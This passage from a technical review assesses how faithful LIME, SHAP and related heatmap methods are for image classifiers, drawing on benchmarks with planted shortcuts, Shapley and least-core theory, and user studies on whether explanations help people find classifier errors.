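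ROAR also has a serious weakness when the aim is to find shortcuts, because it can give a faithful heatmap a poor score. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and a faithful heatmap marks the snow. If the muzzles also distinguish wolves from huskies, a new network trained without the snow can learn to use them. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the heatmap scores poorly. The score therefore depends more on what the images contain than on what the original classifier uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one they explained and that redundant information can hide an effect.

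The shape of the gaps can also reveal what the image shows. If the missing pixels form the outline of a bird, a retrained network may recognise the bird from that alone. ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the gap harder to see. In a row of pixels with the values 0.2, missing, missing and 0.8, the estimates before adding noise would be 0.4 and 0.6. The user can then test the original network without retraining it. But scattered missing pixels are easy to estimate this way, so removing them may remove very little information.

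The ROAR and ROAD tests both favour blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps from several methods without using the network or the images. The blurring therefore could not add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

This bias may explain a poor result for SHAP. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on small images did not fall until ROAR had removed the 70% of pixels that DeepSHAP ranked highest. The methods that did best produced smooth maps, and a slightly weaker method matched them once its map was smoothed. DeepSHAP's maps are usually speckled, so the retrained network could probably infer the missing pixels from their neighbours. LIME with large superpixels would have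 an advantage in this test, because removing a whole superpixel also removes most of the neighbouring pixels.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that the ranking of explanation methods varied widely with the network, the images and the test, and that ROAD's rankings were no more consistent than those from simpler ways of filling in removed pixels.

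### Networks with known answers

Researchers can plant a feature in the data, such as a coloured square that reveals the class, and check whether the explanation highlights it. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, is one of several benchmarks that use synthetic images with known relevant features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object that a trained network may not use the feature its designers intended.

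They demonstrated this with two training images, each containing one shape in the centre and another near the edge. A network learned to tell the two images apart perfectly. It got both right when shown only the shapes near the edge, but only one right when shown only the central shapes. A benchmark that rewarded heatmaps for highlighting both shapes would therefore have penalised a faithful one. Two training images are an extreme case, and varying the shapes independently over thousands of images would make the problem less likely, but the researcher would still have to check what the network learned.

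Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their images contain four coloured patches on a dark grey background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. Every pixel of that colour counts equally in favour of the answer, every pixel of the other three counts against it, and the background doesn't count.

DeepSHAP was the only SHAP estimator that Zhang and colleagues tested on this network. It found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour got positive and negative attributions, although they had identical effects. These errors may be largely due to the reference image. It was black, which looks almost the same as the dark grey background but is a colour the network wasn't built to recognise. Zhang and colleagues had designed the network to respond unpredictably to such colours, to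 imitate how trained networks respond to unfamiliar images. Without this behaviour, DeepSHAP rose from sixth to second of eight methods on Sensitivity-N, which penalises wrong signs. Integrated gradients failed the main test with a black reference and passed with the true background colour, but there is no such comparison for DeepSHAP.

LIME's score depended on how the image was divided into regions. The researchers used the F1 score, which is 1 only if a map marks all the relevant pixels and no others. LIME scored below 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's regions, between 0.5 and 0.6 with quickshift, and above 0.6 with Segment Anything. The last score is close to the best one could expect, because half of the pixels in each patch have the background colour, and a map that evenly marks one whole patch therefore scores only about 0.67. The images also suit Segment Anything, because the evidence is in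 separate objects with clear outlines. Segment Anything would not have this advantage with a classifier that relied on skin texture.

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the right answer, they could also test how well common measures of faithfulness work. They ranked eight explanation methods by F1 score and by three of these measures, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The published correlations don't match the published ranks, so the table also gives the values recalculated from the ranks.

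| Measure | Unknown colours disturb the network: published | Recalculated | Unknown colours have no effect: published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Both versions support the main conclusion that these measures become much less reliable when the fill disturbs the network. LIME had the best F1 score but came third on insertion and deletion. Integrated gradients came first on both but seventh of eight by F1 score. The exact numbers are weak evidence, because only eight methods were compared and the F1 scores in the two conditions were calculated with different pixels counted as relevant.

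An explanation method that fails on a network that only counts coloured pixels is hard to trust on a more complicated one. Passing this test is weaker evidence about the method, because trained networks do more than count coloured pixels.

Training a network on images with a planted feature gives a more realistic test. The researcher can assign the labels at random and then add a small mark that depends on the label, so that only the mark predicts the label. If the network is accurate on new images with the mark and no better than chance without it, it must be using the mark, and a faithful explanation should rank the mark's region first. But a mark with clear edges is easier to find than a cue spread over the whole face.

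### Eleven methods on three networks

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods on a ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The study includes neither LIME nor SHAP. The most closely related methods it covers are Occlusion (the grey-square method) and six versions of integrated gradients, on which GradientSHAP is based. The table shows insertion and deletion results for some of the methods on ImageNet.

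| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ViT-Base, insertion | ViT-Base, deletion | CLIP, insertion | CLIP, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.138 | 0.384 | 0.248 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.406 | 0.142 | 0.360 | 0.067 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.404 | 0.143 | 0.298 | 0.068 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.307 | 0.065 |
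| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.354 | 0.192 | 0.289 | 0.145 |
| Integrated gradients, random directions | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.106 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored best of the 11 methods on insertion and worst on deletion. Even the version of integrated gradients with random directions, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound, did twice as well on deletion. The deletion score probably exaggerates how unfaithful Grad-CAM is, because removing scattered pixels disrupts a network faster than removing one compact area. Grad-CAM does well on insertion because its smooth maps quickly restore a recognisable object.

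The overall ranking combines six measures across ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP. The ranking changes with the network, so it's risky to choose a method because it did well on a different one.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to faithfulness, though. One of the six measures tests stability instead. Two others, PIC and AIC, are supposed to track confidence and correct classification separately, but their published values are identical for every method, so one result seems to count twice. Kowsar and colleagues also rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which removes the sizes and signs that infidelity is meant to check. This weakens their conclusion, drawn from the infidelity results, that the methods differ little in faithfulness.

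Other benchmarks do include LIME and SHAP. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that LIME and KernelSHAP were less faithful on images than on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions, and that the SHAP estimators differed widely. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested LIME and KernelSHAP with 80 superpixels. The highest-scoring part of KernelSHAP's map fell on the object in 96.5% of images and LIME's in 92.6%, compared with 55.6% for plain gradients. On pixel flipping, a form of deletion where lower is better, KernelSHAP scored 5.81, LIME 5.99 and plain gradients 5.91. LIME and KernelSHAP were therefore much better than plain gradients at locating the object, but about the same at finding the pixels that change the classifier's score. Pixel flipping may put them at a disadvantage because it removes single pixels, and all the pixels in a superpixel have the same attribution.

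### Which checks to run

A random ranking is the most important control, but it has to hide areas of the same shape as the explanation does. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on photographs of diseased leaves using deletion, where a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.356 and a random control scored 0.225. The evidence was spread over the whole leaf, so cutting out one compact area left most of it visible. Shape also matters after retraining, but then hiding a compact area does more damage than hiding scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues hid half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the network, its accuracy was 28% with a single rectangle hidden and 71% with scattered pixels hidden.

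For LIME and SHAP, the simplest solution is to keep the regions and shuffle their attributions. If the regions differ greatly in size, the user should shuffle only among regions of similar size.

Beating a shuffled map is weak evidence of faithfulness when the object is usually in the middle of the picture. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested a map that always marks the centre. It scored 15.9 on deletion, close to Grad-CAM's 13.9, although it doesn't depend on the image or the network. For aligned faces, the average heatmap of other people's faces is a good second control, because an explanation that can't beat it hasn't been shown to contain anything specific to the face being explained.

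The following order starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Run deletion and insertion with the explanation's own fill and compare the areas with those from 100 shuffled maps. With 50 regions, this takes about 5,000 runs of the classifier. If the explanation doesn't beat at least 95 of the shuffled maps, the user should add copies or change the regions before going further.
2. Repeat the test with a very different fill. If the explanation now does no better than chance, the first result may have come from the fill.
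3. Compare the explanation with the centre map or the average heatmap.
4. Keep only the top 10% or 20% of the image and see whether the decision stays the same.
5. If the sizes of the attributions matter, hide a few hundred new combinations of regions and compare the changes in the score with the sums of the attributions.
6. Before using the method on many images, plant a mark in a copy of the training data, train a similar network on it and see whether the explanation finds the mark.

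A user can run the first five checks on a single photograph, but to compare LIME with SHAP they should use at least a few hundred and report how often each method scores better. People often want an explanation because they suspect a mistake, so the photographs should include some that the classifier gets wrong. Kowsar and colleagues used only correctly classified images.

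## What a region's attribution does and does not say

Readers can draw wrong conclusions even from an exact and stable attribution. Removing a region with a positive attribution does not necessarily lower the score, and a region with zero attribution can still matter. A classifier whose heatmap highlights the eyes may not recognise faces the way people do.

### Would removing the region lower the score?

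Suppose an image has two regions, C and D. The score is 0 with both hidden, 0.5 with only D visible, 1.0 with only C visible and 0.8 with both visible. Revealing D first adds 0.5, but revealing it after C takes away 0.2, so its Shapley value is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.2}{2} = 0.15.$$

C gets 0.65 and D gets 0.15, which add up to the complete image's score of 0.8, as they should. Yet removing D from the complete image raises the score to 1.0.

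The Shapley value averages two situations, and the reader is asking about only one of them. Sampling error plays no part. LIME with equal weights also gives D 0.15. With the package's default closeness weights, and ignoring the ridge penalty, LIME gives D −0.20, because the copy with everything hidden gets almost no weight. But when an image has 60 regions, these weights barely favour close copies, so LIME can make the same mistake on an ordinary photograph.

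The size of a region's attribution can mislead even when its sign is right. Hiding the eyes of the three-region face lowers the score by 0.70, twice their Shapley value. To measure the effect of removing a region, the user can hide it and run the classifier again, although the result still depends on what fills the hidden area.

### Contextual distractors

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) calls a region like D a contextual distractor. The definition requires only that adding the region to the rest of the image lowers the score of the explained class. The predicted class need not change, and the region may raise the score when less of the image is visible.

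They compare Shapley values with the least core, another rule from game theory. For a set of regions $S$, with $v(S)$ measured from the score with everything hidden, the shortfall is

$$v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

The least core chooses attributions that add up to the full score and keep the largest shortfall as small as possible, where a shortfall is how far a group of regions' total attribution falls below the score it gets by itself. In the two-region case, C scores 1.0 by itself and D scores 0.5, but together they score only 0.8. The least core gives C 0.65 and D 0.15, so each falls short by 0.35. These are also the Shapley values, so the least core doesn't correct the sign of D's attribution here.

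The two rules can differ when there are more regions. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with four useful regions, which add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the score, and two distractors, which add 5 each. The score rises by another 60 only if all four useful regions are visible and both distractors are hidden. The complete image therefore scores 50, and hiding both distractors raises the score to 100.

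| Region | Shapley value | Least core, solver's choice | Least core, smallest squares | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

The Shapley values give both distractors positive credit, while the least core gives the pair −20. Hiding one distractor at a time would not have revealed them as distractors either, because the score would fall from 50 to 45. The Shapley values also depend on the choice of regions. If the two distractors formed a single region, its Shapley value would be −2.

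Nagarajan and colleagues prove when a gap between the two rules must appear. They treat the distractor as one region and assume that its average effect never rises as more of the image becomes visible. Its Shapley value is the plain average of these effects over all sizes of visible set, including small sets in which it helps. The least core can't give it more than its effect on the complete image plus the largest shortfall, because the rest of the image must also get nearly its own score. The Shapley value therefore exceeds the least core's attribution by at least

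$$\text{average effect} - \text{effect on the complete image} - \text{largest shortfall}.$$

For the two-region case this is 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.35 = 0, so the theorem does not guarantee a gap. It is useful only when the distractor's effect falls sharply and the largest shortfall is small.

### The marker and the stove fire

To test this on images, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish dogs, cats and birds, after adding a red marker to every dog photograph and 30% of the cat photographs. For each network, they selected 100 cat photographs in which the marker raised the "cat" logit when there was little evidence of a cat and lowered it when there was a lot. For ResNet-50, the marker raised the logit by 0.351 on average in the fifth of the altered copies with the least evidence of a cat, and lowered it by 0.373 in the fifth with the most.

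They also looked for natural distractors in Salient ImageNet, an image dataset in which people have judged which visual features belong to the main object. They kept regions outside the object whose average effect changed from positive to negative as the score of the surrounding image rose. This gave 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For comparison, they chose 200 other regions per network that affected the score but did not show this reversal.

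| Region | Network | Shapley value | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, per patch | ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Marker, per patch | ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| Natural distractor, total | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Natural distractor, total | ViT-B/16 | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Comparison region, total | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
| Comparison region, total | ViT-B/16 | 1.810 | 1.959 |

The Shapley value was higher than the least core's attribution for more than 80% of the natural distractors, but for only 33% and 41% of the comparison regions. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a copy that already showed strong evidence of a stove lowered the logit from 9.00 to 7.80. Shapley values gave the fire an attribution of 3.60, while the least core gave it 0.85.

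The least core still gave natural distractors positive credit on average, so a reader who looked only at the sign would usually have drawn the same conclusion from either method. The selection also doesn't quite match the definition of a distractor, because it tested whether a region lowered the score in the highest-scoring sampled copies rather than in the complete image.

A more serious problem is that the experiments probably never used the score the theorem depends on, which is that of the complete image without the distractor. In the marker experiment, the program sampled 6,400 sets by showing each of the 64 patches with probability 1/2, then added the fully hidden and complete images. It almost certainly never drew the set that shows everything except the marker. The lower attributions must therefore have come from copies that showed about half the patches and scored well without the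 marker. Adding the missing set would take only one more run per photograph.

Kera and colleagues found that sampling makes distractors harder to identify. They tested this on 60 invented games with 10 or 14 players. The least-core solution with the smallest sum of squares gave negative credit to every distractor when it was computed from all the sets of players, but to only 88% of distractors when it was computed from a tenth of the sets. Shapley values computed from all the sets gave negative credit to 64% of distractors, although they ranked the distractors perfectly by how much harm each one did.

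Scoring every set of regions limits the method to perhaps 16 regions, which already require about 65,000 runs of the classifier. The user must also choose among solutions, because many attributions can have the same largest shortfall. In the six-region example, the solution the solver returned made one distractor look helpful, and choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares removed all differences between the useful regions. The nucleolus, which also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, kept those differences. But with 16 players, half of the nucleolus computations hit a one-hour limit, while the entropic least core, an approximation that Kera and colleagues introduced, took about five seconds once the scores were available.

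Another option is to change the weights. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the marker received less credit as they gave more weight to nearly complete images, and with the strongest emphasis it received less than the least core. But for someone who suspects a particular region, hiding that region is simpler than either approach.

### Does a zero mean that the region is irrelevant?

If D alone had scored 0.2 instead of 0.5, its Shapley value would have been (0.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0, although revealing it raises the score by 0.2 in one situation and lowers it by 0.2 in the other. A region with a Shapley value of zero can therefore still affect the score, even though the dummy axiom guarantees a zero for any region that never changes it.

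Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take. A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

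*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two features. The prediction to explain is in the first row.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 1.25 with feature 2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Feature 1 raises the average by 0.25 when it is fixed first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is zero, while feature 2's is 0.25.

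The arithmetic is right, but whether the attribution to feature 2 is a mistake depends on the question. Feature 2 does affect the output when feature 1 is 0, and SHAP explains the difference between this prediction and an average that includes those cases. Asking what guarantees this prediction is a different question and requires a different value function.

The critics have moved towards this view. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blamed the value function. The 2026 paper replaces that function with one that assigns 1 to a set of features if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this change, feature 1 in the example gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

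This replacement is hard to use for photographs. A strict guarantee has to hold for anything that could appear in the hidden regions, including patterns designed to fool the classifier. If such a pattern in any one region can change the predicted class, only the complete image guarantees the prediction. With 50 regions, each would then get the same score, 0.02, and the heatmap would show no difference between them.

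Létoffé and colleagues avoid this by checking the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. On 20 images of handwritten digits, the five pixels their method ranked as most important had almost no overlap with SHAP's top five (average rank-biased overlap 0.00). The two value functions can therefore give very different explanations of an image classifier, but this result doesn't show which is more useful. Some of the disagreement may also come from near-ties and sampling, because there are hundreds of single pixels to rank.

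### Would changing the region change the score?

Hiding a region is only one way of changing it. A developer may also want to know whether brightening a cheek or recolouring a lesion would raise the score. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show why a positive attribution can't answer this. Their example is a model with a single input,

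$$f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2,$$

where $x$ varies around 0 with a variance of 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so the Shapley value is 2. Someone might conclude that raising $x$ further would help, but 2 is already the maximum.

Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever the input's value. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. But adding 1 to the first raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11. They trace this to the additivity axiom (called linearity above), which suits models that add up separate effects but has no clear justification for other models.

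A redundant feature also changes how SHAP divides credit. Suppose a face classifier adds 0.60 to its score if the mouth and at least one eye are visible. If both eyes form one region, the mouth and the eyes get 0.30 each. If each eye has its own region, the mouth gets 0.40 and each eye gets 0.10, for a combined 0.20. A statement such as "the mouth matters twice as much as the eyes" may therefore reflect the segmentation more than the classifier.

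*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about the problem of local changes for attribution methods that are complete (also called efficient) and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

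A region's attribution can differ from the score's sensitivity to small changes in that region. Suppose an image has a single region with a brightness of 0.6, and the fill is black, with a brightness of 0. One classifier scores 0.9 for any brightness between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.1 for black. The attribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although small changes in brightness have no effect on the score. Another classifier's score rises steeply around 0.6 but is the same at 0.6 as at 0. The attribution is zero, although a slight change in brightness changes the score a lot.

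Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any local behaviour and any attribution. They assume that the background distribution includes values outside the range of changes in question, and that the model can take enough different shapes, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, and without further knowledge of the model, no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing about the effects of small changes.

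This is a worst-case result about all the models a network could represent, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is uninformative about a particular trained network. It also doesn't rule out using an attribution to learn how the replacement that produced it affects the model's output. For example, with one region and a black fill, the attribution is exactly the effect of blacking that region out.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, but Bilodeau and colleagues included it in their experiments. They trained ten networks per dataset and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. On images, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. However, the features were single pixels, and a small change to one pixel rarely changes an image classifier's output much. This is a good reason not to interpret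 individual pixels in a heatmap, but it is weak evidence about superpixels.

An alternative is to ask a narrow question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out whether a skin classifier depends on a lesion's colour, a developer can recolour the lesion in 20 ways, keep its shape the same, and record the scores. This takes far fewer runs than a typical SHAP explanation and tests the change the developer cares about.

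### Does the classifier use the region as people do?

A heatmap that highlights the eyes doesn't show whether the classifier uses their shape, their colour or something else, such as a reflection in a pair of glasses. Heatmaps from a network trained to predict human judgements also may not show what people look at, because networks can make similar predictions for different reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. If two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both models. Its examples are tree-based and linear models, but the same problem appears with images.

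*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. The researchers took six pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small additional network on each to predict the average rating. They did this ten times per network, with different random seeds and training images. The average correlation between predicted and human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.82 given how much the raters disagreed.

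They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that blacks out squares of three sizes. For LIME, they used up to 150 SLIC regions and 1,200 altered copies, each with about 70% of the regions visible.

Within one architecture, the ten versions gave similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Agreement was weaker for the most important areas, and the top 5% of LIME's map had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the pretrained weights never changed, these figures probably overstate how similar the maps would be after retraining the whole network.

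Agreement between architectures was much lower. The correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM, generally low for LIME and near zero for the blacked-out squares, except between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, where the correlation reached 0.35. DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins predicted the ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, so prediction accuracy is no reason to prefer one network's map as a guide to human judgement.

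LIME's surrogates fitted the networks only moderately well. The average R-squared was between 0.44 and 0.60, and values for single images ranged from about 0.21 to 0.82. Some of the disagreement between LIME maps may therefore come from this imperfect fit. Random sampling is a less likely explanation, since the maps agreed well within each architecture and the researchers averaged ten of them before comparing architectures.

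The surrogate fit the two VGG networks best, but those networks were the least relevant to the question. Ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity by tracking quality. After the researchers removed the influence of quality, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity ratings fell to 0.01 and 0.03 for the VGG networks, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four. A high R-squared shows that the surrogate describes the network well, but it doesn't show that the network uses the same cues as people.

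A fairly high R-squared for LIME doesn't ensure that its maps agree with those from another explanation method. Averaging the predictions of all 60 versions of the model raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. For this combined model, LIME's R-squared was about 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by blacking out squares of the image.

Even if every network had highlighted the same region, that would not have shown that people rely on it. A more direct test would change the region, for example by correcting a distorted hand, and compare how the same change affects people's ratings and the network's score. This would still be difficult for cues such as lighting, which may not be confined to one region.

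## Whether the explanations help people find errors

An explanation can be incomplete and still help someone find an error. A developer who notices the snow behind a wolf because of a heatmap can test the classifier on wolves without snow. Researchers have claimed that heatmaps help people find shortcuts such as relying on snow, decide whether to trust a prediction, and review face matches and forgery verdicts. Few have tested these claims with LIME or SHAP on images, so much of the evidence comes from related methods.

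### Huskies in the snow

In the best-known test of LIME on images, Ribeiro and colleagues used their deliberately bad classifier, which labelled an animal "wolf" if there was snow behind it. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier was right about eight photographs and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

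| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the flaw, so they could count how many students found it. But this flaw was unusually easy to find. Snow is visible, fills a separate part of the picture, and is obviously not part of a wolf. Both mistakes also suggested that the classifier relied on snow, and 12 students had guessed this before they saw any explanations.

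The experiment also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The students did not judge a sound classifier either, so their trust could have fallen because heatmaps make people distrust any classifier.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the husky test with better controls and 242 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without seeing heatmaps. In the last round, people who had studied the photographs without heatmaps were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps and 78.1% for those who had seen heatmaps from the grey-square method. Another group, who had seen maps of eye-catching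 areas that had nothing to do with the classifier, scored 61.4%. Heatmaps can therefore help people learn about a visible shortcut, although this study did not include LIME or SHAP.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A shortcut is harder to find when people don't know what to look for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, then trained networks to estimate bone age from the X-rays. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on its shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to other images and checked that the prediction changed to the class linked to it more than 85% of the time.

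They tested four gradient-based heatmap methods. When an X-ray contained the tag, the heatmaps usually marked it. Their average structural similarity to a map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But heatmaps from networks that ignored the tag also resembled that map, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a marked tag was weak evidence that the network used it. LIME and SHAP might raise fewer such false alarms, because hiding a tag that the network ignores should hardly change the score unless the fill changes it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

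A heatmap can't mark a tag on an X-ray that has none, so Adebayo and colleagues checked whether heatmaps of untagged X-rays still differed between a network that had learned the shortcut and one that hadn't. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The heatmaps therefore differed, but a developer with only one network has nothing to compare them with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about whether some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, but it also compares networks that have the shortcut with networks that don't.

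The choice of images to explain therefore matters. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, an algorithm that selects a few explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. It worked well on text, where the same word appears in many documents. To use it on photographs, a program would have to recognise that the snow in one picture corresponds to the snow in another, a problem they left for future work. Until this is solved, a developer can explain some images from every hospital or camera, and as many of the classifier's mistakes as possible.

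Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. Participants who got no warning and saw no explanation gave both the sound and the flawed classifier a median rating of 4. Among unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median was 4 for the sound classifier and 3 for the flawed one. The heatmaps seem to have made people more hesitant, but only enough to bring the rating to the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and who used TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names in advance.

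LIME's success in finding identification codes on scanned documents doesn't settle the matter, because earlier researchers had already discovered that networks relied on them.

### Deciding whether a prediction is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 non-experts a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. The researchers dropped SHAP after a pilot study because its heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

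| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two-thirds of the labels in these image sets were wrong, some because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the usual mix of ImageNet photographs, heatmaps looked more helpful, raising accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%. But the map made without the classifier provided much of the same benefit, so people may have gained more from having the object pointed out than from learning what the classifier used.

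In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted many wrong predictions. Participants saw a bird photograph with a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted species, whose name was hidden. They judged 72.4% of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. There was no group without heatmaps, so some participants may have accepted predictions because they assumed that classifiers are usually right. In a second task, participants saw heatmaps for four species and had to choose the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier's prediction was right. When it was wrong, they succeeded only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the heatmaps were of almost no use in the cases where a human check matters most.

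Colin and colleagues got a similar result with photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. None of the six heatmap methods helped people predict the classifier's answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps showed people where to look but not what to look for. They also found that good results on the deletion test did not predict which heatmaps would help people, though this finding rests on only six methods and three tasks.

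There is less evidence about LIME itself. Tan and colleagues asked ten people to rate how much it helped them understand wrong predictions, and the average rating was 2.33 out of 5. In a small pilot study by Sokol and Flach, every participant found LIME easy or very easy to use, but they performed worse with it than with the researchers' own decision-tree method. The researchers concluded that the participants were overconfident. Developers of competing methods ran both studies.

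| Study | Explanations that people used | LIME or SHAP on images? |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | LIME | LIME |
| Tan and colleagues | LIME, GLIME | LIME |
| Sokol and Flach | LIME, LIMEtree | LIME |
| Colin and colleagues | grey squares, Grad-CAM, four gradient methods | neither |
| Adebayo and colleagues | SmoothGrad, TCAV, influential training images | neither |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation, similar photographs | SHAP in the pilot only |
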